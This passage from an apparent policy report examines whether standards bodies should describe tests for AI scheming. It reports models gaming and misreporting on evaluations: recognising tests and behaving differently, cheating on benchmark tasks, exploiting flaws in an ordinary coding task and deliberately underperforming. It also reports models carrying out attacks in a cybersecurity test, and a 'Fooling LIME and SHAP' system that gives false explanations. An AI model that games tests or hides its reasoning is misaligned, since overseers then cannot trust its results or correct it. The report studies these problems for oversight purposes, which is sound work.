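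To test whether the model had simply made a factual mistake, Järviniemi and colleagues asked it directly about the situations it faced. It frequently attacked even when it had said that an attack would harm real people. Summerfield and colleagues wanted this kind of check because it tests a mundane explanation instead of assuming a sinister one. Järviniemi and colleagues also found similar results in models from other providers, which makes a quirk of one model less likely.

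Järviniemi and colleagues recommended that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That advice is sensible because a model could also mistake real work for a simulation. The two investigations did not settle why newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagreed over whether the reason was improved training or awareness of the test.

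### How often models recognise a test

It has become very common for models to recognise tests. In one test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it might be under evaluation, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening. Some were weakening faster than AISI had expected, according to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026).

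AISI also found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing down any working, competition mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model could only solve problems that would take about six minutes. Graders who rely on written reasoning to distinguish a lie from a mistake will therefore sometimes have none to read. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when bad behaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend towards unwritten reasoning will reverse by itself.

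*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. A laboratory called Neo Research made the finding, which covered models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

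Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is much lower than 96%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema reports that 43% of the model's audit transcripts scored 6 or higher for awareness, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. For Mythos Preview, *Overview*, from the outside summary of its card, gives yet another figure, of about 29%. These numbers count different things:

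| Model | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2, in AISI's test | 96% | Runs in which the model considered whether it was under evaluation |
| Mythos 5.2, in Anthropic's audit | 43% | Transcripts in which a judge connected internal signs of awareness to a concrete choice |
| Mythos Preview, in Anthropic's audit | About 29% | Transcripts in which the model privately considered whether this was a test |

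The apparent 50% rise in awareness between the last two figures could come partly or entirely from their different definitions. Comparisons can mislead even when the definition stays the same. Awareness was about 30% higher in Mythos Preview's audit than for Opus 4.6, but *Automated Behavioral Audit* attributes this more to how the model phrased its refusals than to a change in its reasoning.

Any of these measures could also be too low, because a model can recognize a test without writing that down. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic observed that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

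### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Tests would still be informative if a model recognised every one of them but behaved exactly as it does in real use. Anthropic found that recognising tests had only modest effects on Sonnet 5's behaviour. For Mythos 5.2, cheema complains that the company gives little or no estimate of the effect's size or even its direction.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations in production. The evaluations tested how an agent responds to a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six models did worse in the evaluations than in production, although one might expect models to behave better when they suspect a test. The gaps were largest in the models that most often misstated what the evaluation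 was testing.

They then changed what the models believed. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's true purpose shifted its success rate substantially, and telling it a false purpose shifted the rate substantially in the opposite direction. For instance, a model that thinks a test measures speed might ignore a warning that it would respect in normal work. Measuring only whether a model suspects a test could therefore miss what it thinks the test is for, which matters more.

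A smaller experiment on Anthropic's models fits this explanation. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models on a task where they could cheat, with and without a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line, the cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. The rate for Fable 5.1 hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The line revealed both that the task was a test and what the test measured.

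Fable 5.2 seldom cheated in the rest of peralice's benchmark, but it exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task that nobody had designed as a trap. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The comparison between the two versions of Fable should still worry a committee, because a test that worked acceptably on one version could give a badly misleading result on the next version a few months later.

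### What a clean result can prove

The earlier calculation gave a 95% upper limit of about 3 ÷ n on the failure rate after n clean runs, or 0.1% after 3,000 runs. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

This result requires the runs to be independent, and repeated runs of one scenario usually are not. If a model behaves well in one run, it will probably behave well when it faces the same memo again. Survey statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size:

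effective n = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With 30 scenarios, 100 runs of each and a modest correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 275 independent runs, and the limit rises to roughly 1.1%. If all runs of a scenario turn out the same way, the developer effectively has 30 observations and a limit of about 10%. Adding new scenarios would lower the limit much more than rerunning the old ones.

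Evaluation awareness breaks the other condition, that the tests resemble use. Suppose a model never takes a concealed action when it recognises a test, and takes one at rate q when it does not. If it recognises a share a of the test runs, its failure rate in testing is (1 − a)q. A clean record then limits (1 − a)q to 3 ÷ n, and so:

q ≤ 3 ÷ [(1 − a)n]

For 3,000 independent clean runs, the limit on q depends heavily on a:

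| Share of test runs the model recognises | 95% limit on the rate when it does not |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 1% |
| 96% | 2.5% |
| 100% | None |

At 96%, the developer would need 75,000 clean runs to get back to a limit of 0.1%. At 100%, no number of runs would help, because the developer would never observe the behaviour it wants to measure.

Without knowing how recognising a test affects Mythos 5.2's behaviour, a developer cannot tell whether 0.1% is too low, too high or about right, and cannot conclude that the model might scheme in 2.5% of real tasks. AISI counted the runs in which the model considered the possibility of a test, which is weaker than recognising one, and the model may behave the same way regardless. The unrecognised runs might also be unusual, for example because they were short and gave the model little chance to misbehave. In Hsu and Arnesen's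 comparison, the tests made models look worse than they were in production, so a correction based on this formula would have moved the estimate in the wrong direction.

Developers can try to reduce the problem by making scenarios more realistic, replaying real tasks or suppressing the model's internal signs of recognising a test, though suppression depends on interpretability methods that have their own weaknesses. Comparing test results with monitored production, as Hsu and Arnesen did, seems the most direct check. But it works only for behaviour that a monitor can observe, and a monitor is most likely to miss successful concealment.

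### Why tests give lower limits on ability

A developer might argue that its model could not scheme effectively even if it tried. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations cannot establish this claim about capability. Completing a task shows that a model has the ability to do it, but a model that fails may still have an ability that the evaluators did not bring out.

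A model's true ability is the best performance anyone could get from it by any method, such as better prompts, more tools or further training. Evaluators measure the best performance among the methods they have tried. Trying another method can raise that figure but never lower it, so the measured ability is always a lower limit on the true ability.

Barnett and Thiergart give a cybersecurity example in which an evaluation underestimated what a model could do. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of a certain type in the first evaluation. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

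As in *Declare and Justify*, they are more optimistic when the danger is human misuse. Evaluators then only have to bring out what an attacker could, and they may have advantages over the attacker, such as access to a version of the model without safety training.

A model might deliberately underperform on its own initiative, though further training can counter this, as it did in the sandbagging game. Barnett and Thiergart argue, however, that evaluators cannot train a model on answers that nobody has, such as an undiscovered type of security flaw. This limits the method for the most advanced abilities, but people can demonstrate much of the behaviour in a scheming assessment, such as editing a log file.

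Tests for bad tendencies are similarly one-sided. Barnett and Thiergart discuss "honeypots", situations in which a model could apparently do harm without anyone noticing. Harmful behaviour is evidence of misalignment, but a model that does no harm may be aligned or may have recognised the test. Barnett and Thiergart consider these limits impossible to overcome as long as evaluators rely on observed behaviour. This is a strong argument against treating a clean result as proof, but it may be too pessimistic about partial assurance, since a developer can still narrow the range of plausible failures by testing under more varied conditions.

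### What a committee could specify

A committee could already require developers to report how they ran a scheming assessment, because that requirement does not depend on whether the assessment is valid. The report would include the number of scenarios and the number of runs of each, since the total number of runs alone can greatly exaggerate the evidence. It would also include the result of a control condition in which the model had nothing to gain from concealment.

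Scoring rules are also ready for a standard if the committee specifies what a rule must contain and allows different rules. Each rule should define a concealed action by what an observer can see, state whether omissions count, and give the grader's error rates on transcripts that people have checked. Readers would then know why two developers using different rules reported different rates of concealed action.

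Recognition rates are also worth reporting, although laboratories measure them differently. The committee could write: "For each scenario, the provider shall report the share of runs in which the model recognised or suspected a test, how the provider measured that share, and the failure rates in runs with and without recognition." A difference between the two failure rates would not prove that recognition caused it, because the model may recognise some kinds of scenario more easily than others. The committee could therefore also recommend an experiment like Hsu and Arnesen's, in which the developer varies what it tells the model about the test's purpose and compares the results.

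Pass thresholds are not ready for a standard. A limit of one concealed action in 300 runs would be easy to verify, but it would reward developers whose models were better at spotting tests, even if no developer intended this. The committee also has no established practice to copy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes Anthropic's method for deciding whether a model has reached a higher risk category as gathering data "and then we vibe". He thinks this usually leads to good decisions, and he tentatively agrees that the risk of misalignment from Mythos 5.2 was low. However, an independent assessor could not apply this method as a rule.

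Failed tests are easier to use than passed ones, because a concealed action in a test is evidence even when the absence of one is not. The committee could require a provider to investigate each confirmed concealed action, test whether a misunderstanding or an instruction in the scenario explains it, and publish the conclusion. This requirement would have applied to the nine runs in AISI's cybersecurity test, and no one would first have had to decide what rate of unsanctioned actions is acceptable.

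## Whether provisional text stays provisional

A committee that describes scheming tests in a Technical Report or an informative annex expects readers to treat the text as a description, and expects to revise it when the methods change. Supporters of early guidance rely on both expectations, and anyone who wants to keep even descriptions out of standards has to doubt at least one. Lawmakers, customers or auditors could begin to treat the text as a requirement, or the committee could leave it in print after the methods had changed. In either case, a weak test could gain legitimacy without experimental evidence to support it.

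### A list that readers "can use to comply"

The introduction to TS 6254, the specification on explainability, describes the document's list of approaches as one that stakeholders "can use to comply with regulatory requirements". Readers might come to treat this as a firmer claim than it is. In ISO/IEC drafting, "can" expresses only a possibility, and the sentence does not name a law or promise that any listed approach will satisfy one.

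A lender might still read the specification as a safe harbour. Its compliance officer could choose one of the listed methods, generate an explanation for each refused loan, and note in the file that the method appears in an ISO/IEC document. An auditor with little time might accept that. The retailer iTeh already lists "assessing explanation sufficiency for compliance" among the uses for regulators and auditors on its sales page for the specification, although the specification's scope does not include deciding when an explanation is sufficient.

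This is a reason for concern, but it is not evidence that an auditor or court has accepted TS 6254 as proof of compliance. ISO/IEC published it only 15 months ago. Whether an auditor or court would accept it depends on the applicable law, and EU law is much stricter about this than the wording of the introduction might suggest.

### Informative text in EU law

The first harmonised standard under the AI Act, EN 18286, covers quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) promotes it as a clearer way to demonstrate conformity, especially with Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system.

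In the enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the legal presumption of conformity attaches to the "normative clauses" in the table in Annex ZA. The table matches, for example, the Act's requirement for testing procedures to clause 8.4, on verification and validation, and marks one paragraph of Article 17 as "not covered". It does not include the draft's informative annexes.

They could not appear in this table. The European Commission's *Verification of conditions for the publication of references of harmonised standards* (2016), a checklist for its own officials, allows the table to refer only to normative elements. It also rules out any presumption of conformity for content unrelated to the legal requirements. CEN-CENELEC's *Checklist for standards in response to a standardization request* also excludes Technical Reports and Technical Specifications from the table. If a harmonised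 standard had an informative annex on scheming, whether a provider followed the annex would not affect its presumption of conformity.

The same checklists would stop several of the clauses that the delegation might want to make binding:

- The original audit clause required an independent assessor. CEN-CENELEC's checklist bars clauses that impose testing by a particular party, so this one would probably fail even if interpretability audits were reliable.
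- A list of scheming tests from which the provider could choose freely would also fail. The checklist allows a choice only if the standard gives a clear, objective and reproducible criterion for making it.
- A clause that specified a test but no result to achieve would leave a gap in the Commission's eyes. It might support a legal duty to have testing procedures, but not a duty to reach some level of safety.
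- The sentence from TS 6254 about complying with regulation would be vulnerable, because an introduction may not contain legal interpretations.

CENELEC's *Drafting EN IEC standards for citation in the OJEU* adds that technical requirements unrelated to the law should go in separate clauses, to avoid confusion with those that are related to it. Bisconti and Galisai warn that a vague mapping between clauses and legal provisions weakens the presumption of conformity and makes litigation more likely.

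These rules keep informative text from gaining legal effect, but they mean fewer people check it. According to *Annex Z* (Mlanao, 2025), a training presentation for standards committees, technical comments by the Commission's consultants on anything not linked through that annex count only as recommendations. A committee could therefore ignore a consultant who pointed out that its informative annex on scheming described a discredited test.

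The "informative" label can also seem inconsistent with the wording. Annex A of the draft of EN 18286, on consulting people about their fundamental rights, is informative, yet it repeatedly states what the provider "should" do, for instance that consultations should begin before design work does. An assessor who knows that "should" marks a recommendation might reasonably ask why a provider had skipped one. Annex ZA, which determines which clauses carry the presumption, is also informative. Informative text can therefore be important even though a provider cannot fail to conform with it.

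A description could also enter a harmonised standard through a normative reference, which is an instruction to apply part of another document. Smith explains in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that applying the second document then effectively becomes part of gaining the presumption of conformity. The draft of EN 18286 contains no normative references, which Smith describes as a deliberate choice to let providers use different technical approaches. A later committee could decide to include them. Under CENELEC's guidance, normative references should generally be to European, ISO or IEC standards, and the consultants check them, so a description is very unlikely to enter this way by accident.

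EU law therefore makes it fairly hard for informative text to become a formal requirement, but does less to prevent its informal use. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models obliges its signatories to carry out "state-of-the-art" evaluations without listing them. An official interpreting that phrase could easily turn to an ISO/IEC catalogue of tests, and a provider that had used none of those tests would then have to explain why.

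### California's reference to standards

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, takes a different approach. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first US safety law for the most advanced AI. The law requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they approach "incorporating" national standards, international standards and best practices agreed by industry.

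This is a duty to describe an approach. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, confirm that the law does not specify which standards or methods a framework must contain. A developer could presumably write that it had considered a Technical Report on scheming and decided not to use it. But commentators have already described the duty in stronger terms:

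| Source | What a developer does about standards |
|---|---|
| CalMatters' *SB 53*, which carries a summary of the bill | Describes how it "approaches" incorporating them |
| JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a compliance guide | Incorporates them |
| Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, an explainer | Shows "alignment" with them |

Neither the guide nor the explainer has legal force, and the wording in both may just be shorthand. They still matter because a compliance manager is more likely to read a guide than the statute. Someone who worked from the guide's checklist would conclude that the company had to incorporate international standards, when the law only requires the company to describe how it approaches doing so.

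Under SB 53, a developer can also turn a description into an obligation by committing to it in its framework. Singer and Phillips-Robins point out that the law requires a company to follow the standards and methods it sets out there. If a developer wrote, "We run every scheming test described in the ISO/IEC report", those tests would become compulsory for that developer, even though the report itself could not contain even a recommendation. If the developer skipped one, the state attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

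The developer could avoid the problem by changing its framework, provided it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could also promise only to "take account of" the report, as its lawyers would probably advise. The law may therefore make an informative text in effect binding mainly for the developers that make the most specific promises.

Some advocates want this hardening to go further. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a federal law should let agencies begin formal standard-setting and hold companies to the resulting standards, which could draw on best practices from industry's own commitments. Under such a law, an early catalogue of scheming tests would be an obvious starting point for binding rules. That might be a good outcome if the agency first checked which tests worked, but the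 committee that published the catalogue could not ensure that the agency did so.

### How long old advice can stand

ISO/IEC rules make it easy to keep a document unchanged. A first edition can stand for up to five years, and each confirmation can add up to 12. TS 6254 could therefore stay as it is until the end of 2030, and ISO/IEC could then confirm it until 2042 and again after that.

These are maximums, and ISO/IEC let a committee bring the stability date forward or propose a revision at any time. At the start of each year, national bodies receive a list of the documents that will reach their stability dates, so that they can consult the documents' users. The review that follows should consider whether a document has become outdated.

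The methods change much faster than even an attentive committee is likely to revise its text. In peralice's small experiment, disclosing the benchmark hardly affected Fable 5.1 but sharply reduced cheating by Fable 5.2. A report that recommended disclosing the test based on the Fable 5.1 result would have been wrong about Fable 5.2 within months. If a developer released a new version every four months, a document with a five-year stability date would have to cover 15 versions.

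Confirming a document is also less work than revising it. To revise it, the committee has to appoint a project leader, assign a working group, set target dates and call for experts, and the people who know most about scheming tests are usually busy running them. The working group can issue a clarification in about four weeks, but a clarification is not allowed to change the document's provisions.

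Withdrawal is the quickest remedy for bad advice, which is a good reason to publish unsettled methods separately. If the committee decides by correspondence, the ballot must last at least six weeks. A committee that learned a test had stopped working could therefore withdraw a separate Technical Report in less than two months, perhaps long before it agreed on a replacement. To remove four pages from the annex of a useful standard, it would have to amend or revise the standard.

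Only a PAS and an International Workshop Agreement have a six-year limit, and converting them to another type of document could defeat the limit's purpose. A committee could turn a PAS on scheming into a Technical Specification, which has no maximum life, by a two-thirds vote and keep all its requirements. With only a simple majority, it could publish a Technical Report, but it would have to remove the requirements. The deadline does at least require supporters of the text to win a vote.

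European procedures make a test even harder to remove once it is in a harmonised standard. Under CEN-CENELEC's checklist, a revised standard should cover at least the same risks as the previous one, and reduce them by at least as much, unless the committee justifies the change. This rule makes sense for physical safeguards such as the guard on a circular saw, but to remove a discredited scheming test, the committee would first have to argue that the test had never reduced the risk. The Commission acknowledges in its checklist that restricting or removing a citation later is "much more cumbersome" than attaching a notice at the start.

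Dated references also delay improvements. European rules normally require a harmonised standard to cite a particular edition of any document it relies on, so later improvements do not apply automatically. Suppose a harmonised standard cited the 2027 edition of a specification on scheming tests. If ISO/IEC replaced the weakest test in 2028, providers seeking the presumption of conformity would still have to use the 2027 edition until CEN and CENELEC revised their standard and the Commission cited the revised standard.

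### Forensic science: standards that required very little

American courts relied on several forensic methods for decades before anyone properly measured their error rates. *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*, a 2009 report by a committee of the US National Academies, concluded that nuclear DNA analysis was the only method rigorously shown to connect evidence to a particular person or source consistently and with a high degree of certainty.

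The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) went further in a 2016 report, *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*. It wanted "black-box" studies, in which examiners judge samples whose origin the researchers know, so that the researchers can count the mistakes. By this test, the council found fingerprint comparison valid but far from infallible. It estimated that the rate of false matches could be as high as 1 in 306 based on one study and 1 in 18 based on another. It found only one suitable study of matching bullets to guns, and no adequate basis for bite-mark analysis.

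In the meantime, NIST and the Department of Justice had set up the Organization of Scientific Area Committees (OSAC) to improve forensic standards. In *Vacuous standards* (2020), Geoffrey Stewart Morrison and colleagues complained that some standards that began in OSAC had few requirements, which were often vague and which a laboratory could meet with little effort. Their most serious objection was that a laboratory could comply fully and still not have a scientifically valid method.

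Such a standard can do harm because of how courts assess expert evidence. Under the US Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert*, a federal judge may consider, among other things, whether standards control how an expert applies a technique. A prosecutor can point to a published standard and a laboratory that complies with it, and the judge may not notice how little the standard requires. A developer could similarly point to its compliance with a clause such as "The provider shall validate its scheming test and record the validation." Running ten scenarios and recording the test as validated would satisfy that clause.

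In January 2021 the Department of Justice rejected several of PCAST's central claims, arguing that comparing patterns is not measurement and that a particular design of black-box study is not the only way to establish validity. *Vacuous standards* prompted a published response, to which Morrison and a larger group replied. The most reasonable argument for a standard with few requirements is that a laboratory's written validation plan gives a defence lawyer something to challenge, and that the committee can add requirements later. That argument depends on the committee adding them and on courts treating the standard as a first step in the meantime.

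Courts can eventually recognize the limits. In 2023, in *Abruquah v. State*, Maryland's highest court ruled that a firearms examiner should not have testified without qualification that bullets came from a particular gun. But the ruling came seven years after the PCAST report and 14 years after the National Academies report.

The forensic standards contained requirements, so this precedent is weak evidence about purely descriptive text. It shows the risk of weak requirements, which a committee might publish in a PAS or in a standard on claims and evidence. Forensic methods were also easier to validate than scheming assessments are. A researcher can fire a known gun and check whether an examiner matches the bullet correctly, whereas nobody knows the true scheming rate of a commercial model. Since validation took decades for bullets, a committee that publishes a clause on scheming should not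 assume that the methods behind it will soon be validated.

### Explanations that satisfy a rule without informing anyone

Explainable AI is a closer precedent because its methods overlap with those in TS 6254. Two popular tools, LIME and SHAP, produce post hoc explanations by changing details of a case and seeing how the model's output changes. If the decision changes with an applicant's income but not with her postcode, the tool reports that income mattered.

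*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed how a dishonest developer could exploit this. The altered cases often look unlike those of real people, because the tools combine details at random. The researchers built a system that detected the difference and discriminated by race in realistic cases but used a harmless feature in artificial ones. The tools then often attributed its decisions to the harmless feature. A lender with such a system could give every applicant a false explanation produced by a well-known method.

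Evaluation awareness creates the same weakness in scheming tests, since in both cases the system behaves well on inputs that look like a test. Slack and colleagues designed their system to deceive, but a language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Slack and colleagues' experiment shows that the deception is possible, but does not measure how often companies attempt it.

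Honest explanations can also be misunderstood. Kaur, Nori and colleagues found in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) that data scientists trusted interpretability tools too much and often misused them. Few participants could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. If specialists struggle with these explanations, a loan applicant may learn very little from one.

*Post-hoc explanations fail to achieve their purpose in adversarial contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) draws a legal conclusion about disputes such as one between a bank that has refused a loan and the applicant who wants to challenge the refusal. Different post hoc methods can give different explanations of the same decision, and there is usually no agreed way to tell which is right, so the bank can choose whichever suits it and still claim to have explained the decision. A non-exhaustive list of methods,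 such as the one in TS 6254, gives the bank more to choose from, but it also gives the applicant's expert alternatives to ask about.

US credit law contains an illustration that readers could mistake for a rule. Lenders must tell rejected applicants the specific main reasons for the decision, and the regulations include a sample form with a checklist of common reasons. In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned lenders, including those that use AI, that ticking the nearest reason on the form was not enough if it did not reflect the real one. The form was only an aid, but the agency evidently thought some lenders might treat its checklist as the complete set of permissible reasons.

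In these examples, a law already required an explanation, so companies had a strong reason to look for the easiest acceptable one. A Technical Report on interpretability would not create that incentive by itself. The risk would grow if a legislator later required "interpretability evidence" without specifying what it had to establish, because developers would then look for a published list of methods and find one in the report.

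### Nanotechnology: specifications that matured

Provisional documents can also be revised and become full standards, as their supporters hope. ISO's committee on nanotechnology began work in 2005, when laboratories were still developing ways to measure very small particles and did not share a vocabulary. In 2008 it published a Technical Specification, TS 27687, that defined terms such as nanoparticle and nanofibre. A revised specification replaced it in 2015. In 2023 ISO combined the revised text with related documents in an International Standard, ISO 80004-1.

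The committee's work on measurement followed a similar course, but less consistently. A 2013 specification on the characteristics of nanoparticles in powder form, and how to measure them, became an International Standard in 2020. But a 2010 specification on examining carbon nanotubes with near-infrared light was still a Technical Specification after the committee revised it in 2019.

This is good evidence that a committee can publish early and revise later. It would be stronger if someone had counted how many of the field's early specifications the committee revised, withdrew or merely confirmed, since a few successes could give too favourable an impression. The timescale is also discouraging, as the basic vocabulary took 15 years to become an International Standard and the method for powders took seven.

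Nanotechnology laboratories could also check their methods against physical objects. In 2008 NIST released reference samples of gold particles with diameters of about 10, 30 and 60 nanometres. If a laboratory measured the 30-nanometre sample as 45, it knew something was wrong. Gold particles also change little from year to year, so results from 2008 were still useful in 2023.

Scheming tests have no equivalent sample, because a model deliberately trained to scheme may be a poor substitute for one that developed scheming without such training. The nanotechnology precedent therefore applies best to vocabulary. A committee could define "concealed action" in a Technical Specification now and expect to improve the definition later, much as ISO improved its definition of a nanoparticle. It has less reason to expect a particular test to improve in the same way.

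### Which safeguards would help

If a committee gives each method a maturity grade, the grade needs a date and a reason, such as "one laboratory, 2026, no independent replication", so that an auditor can see when it is old. Such labels help people who look for them but do little to restrain someone who wants to cite the document anyway. The PCAST report, for example, in effect graded forensic methods, and courts were slow to act on it.

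An annex on limitations has the same weakness and is easier to overlook. In TS 6254, the sentence about complying with regulation comes before page 1, while "Concerns and limitations" begins on page 61. Placing each limitation beside its method would help, but a sales page or compliance guide might still omit it, as summaries of SB 53 omitted the word "approaches". The most important limitation should therefore be part of the method's description, as in "This test can reveal concealed actions but cannot rule them out."

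Expiry dates guard against stale text even when readers are careless. The committee could choose an early stability date and state in the text that it intends to withdraw the document on that date unless it has reviewed new evidence. This promise would not be enforceable under ISO/IEC rules, but breaking it would be awkward for the committee, and any delegation that wanted the document withdrawn would have a strong argument.

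The committee could also ban people from citing the document as proof of compliance. ISO tried something similar with ISO 26000, its 2010 guidance on social responsibility. The text states that it is not appropriate for certification or for regulatory or contractual use, and that offering to certify an organisation to it would misrepresent its purpose. This made false claims easier to challenge, but it did not stop others from building on the guidance. In 2011 Denmark's standards body published DS 49001, which turned the guidance into requirements that organisations could be certified against.

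A Technical Report cannot contain requirements, so the committee could replace the ban with a statement of fact: "This document does not provide a basis for claiming that a model is safe or that a provider has met a legal requirement." An auditor who saw the report in a developer's compliance file could quote that sentence to the developer. The sentence would do little to stop a legislature from citing the report, since a committee cannot limit what a law may cite.

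The Commission can limit reliance on a text more effectively. When it cites a harmonised standard, it can publish a notice that excludes the presumption of conformity for requirements the standard does not satisfy. If a future European Standard contained a scheming test, the Commission could accept the rest of the text and exclude the presumption for any safety requirement the test was meant to support. California's SB 53 has no similar filter, and each developer decides what to adopt, so an early text on scheming would need to be worded most carefully for readers there.
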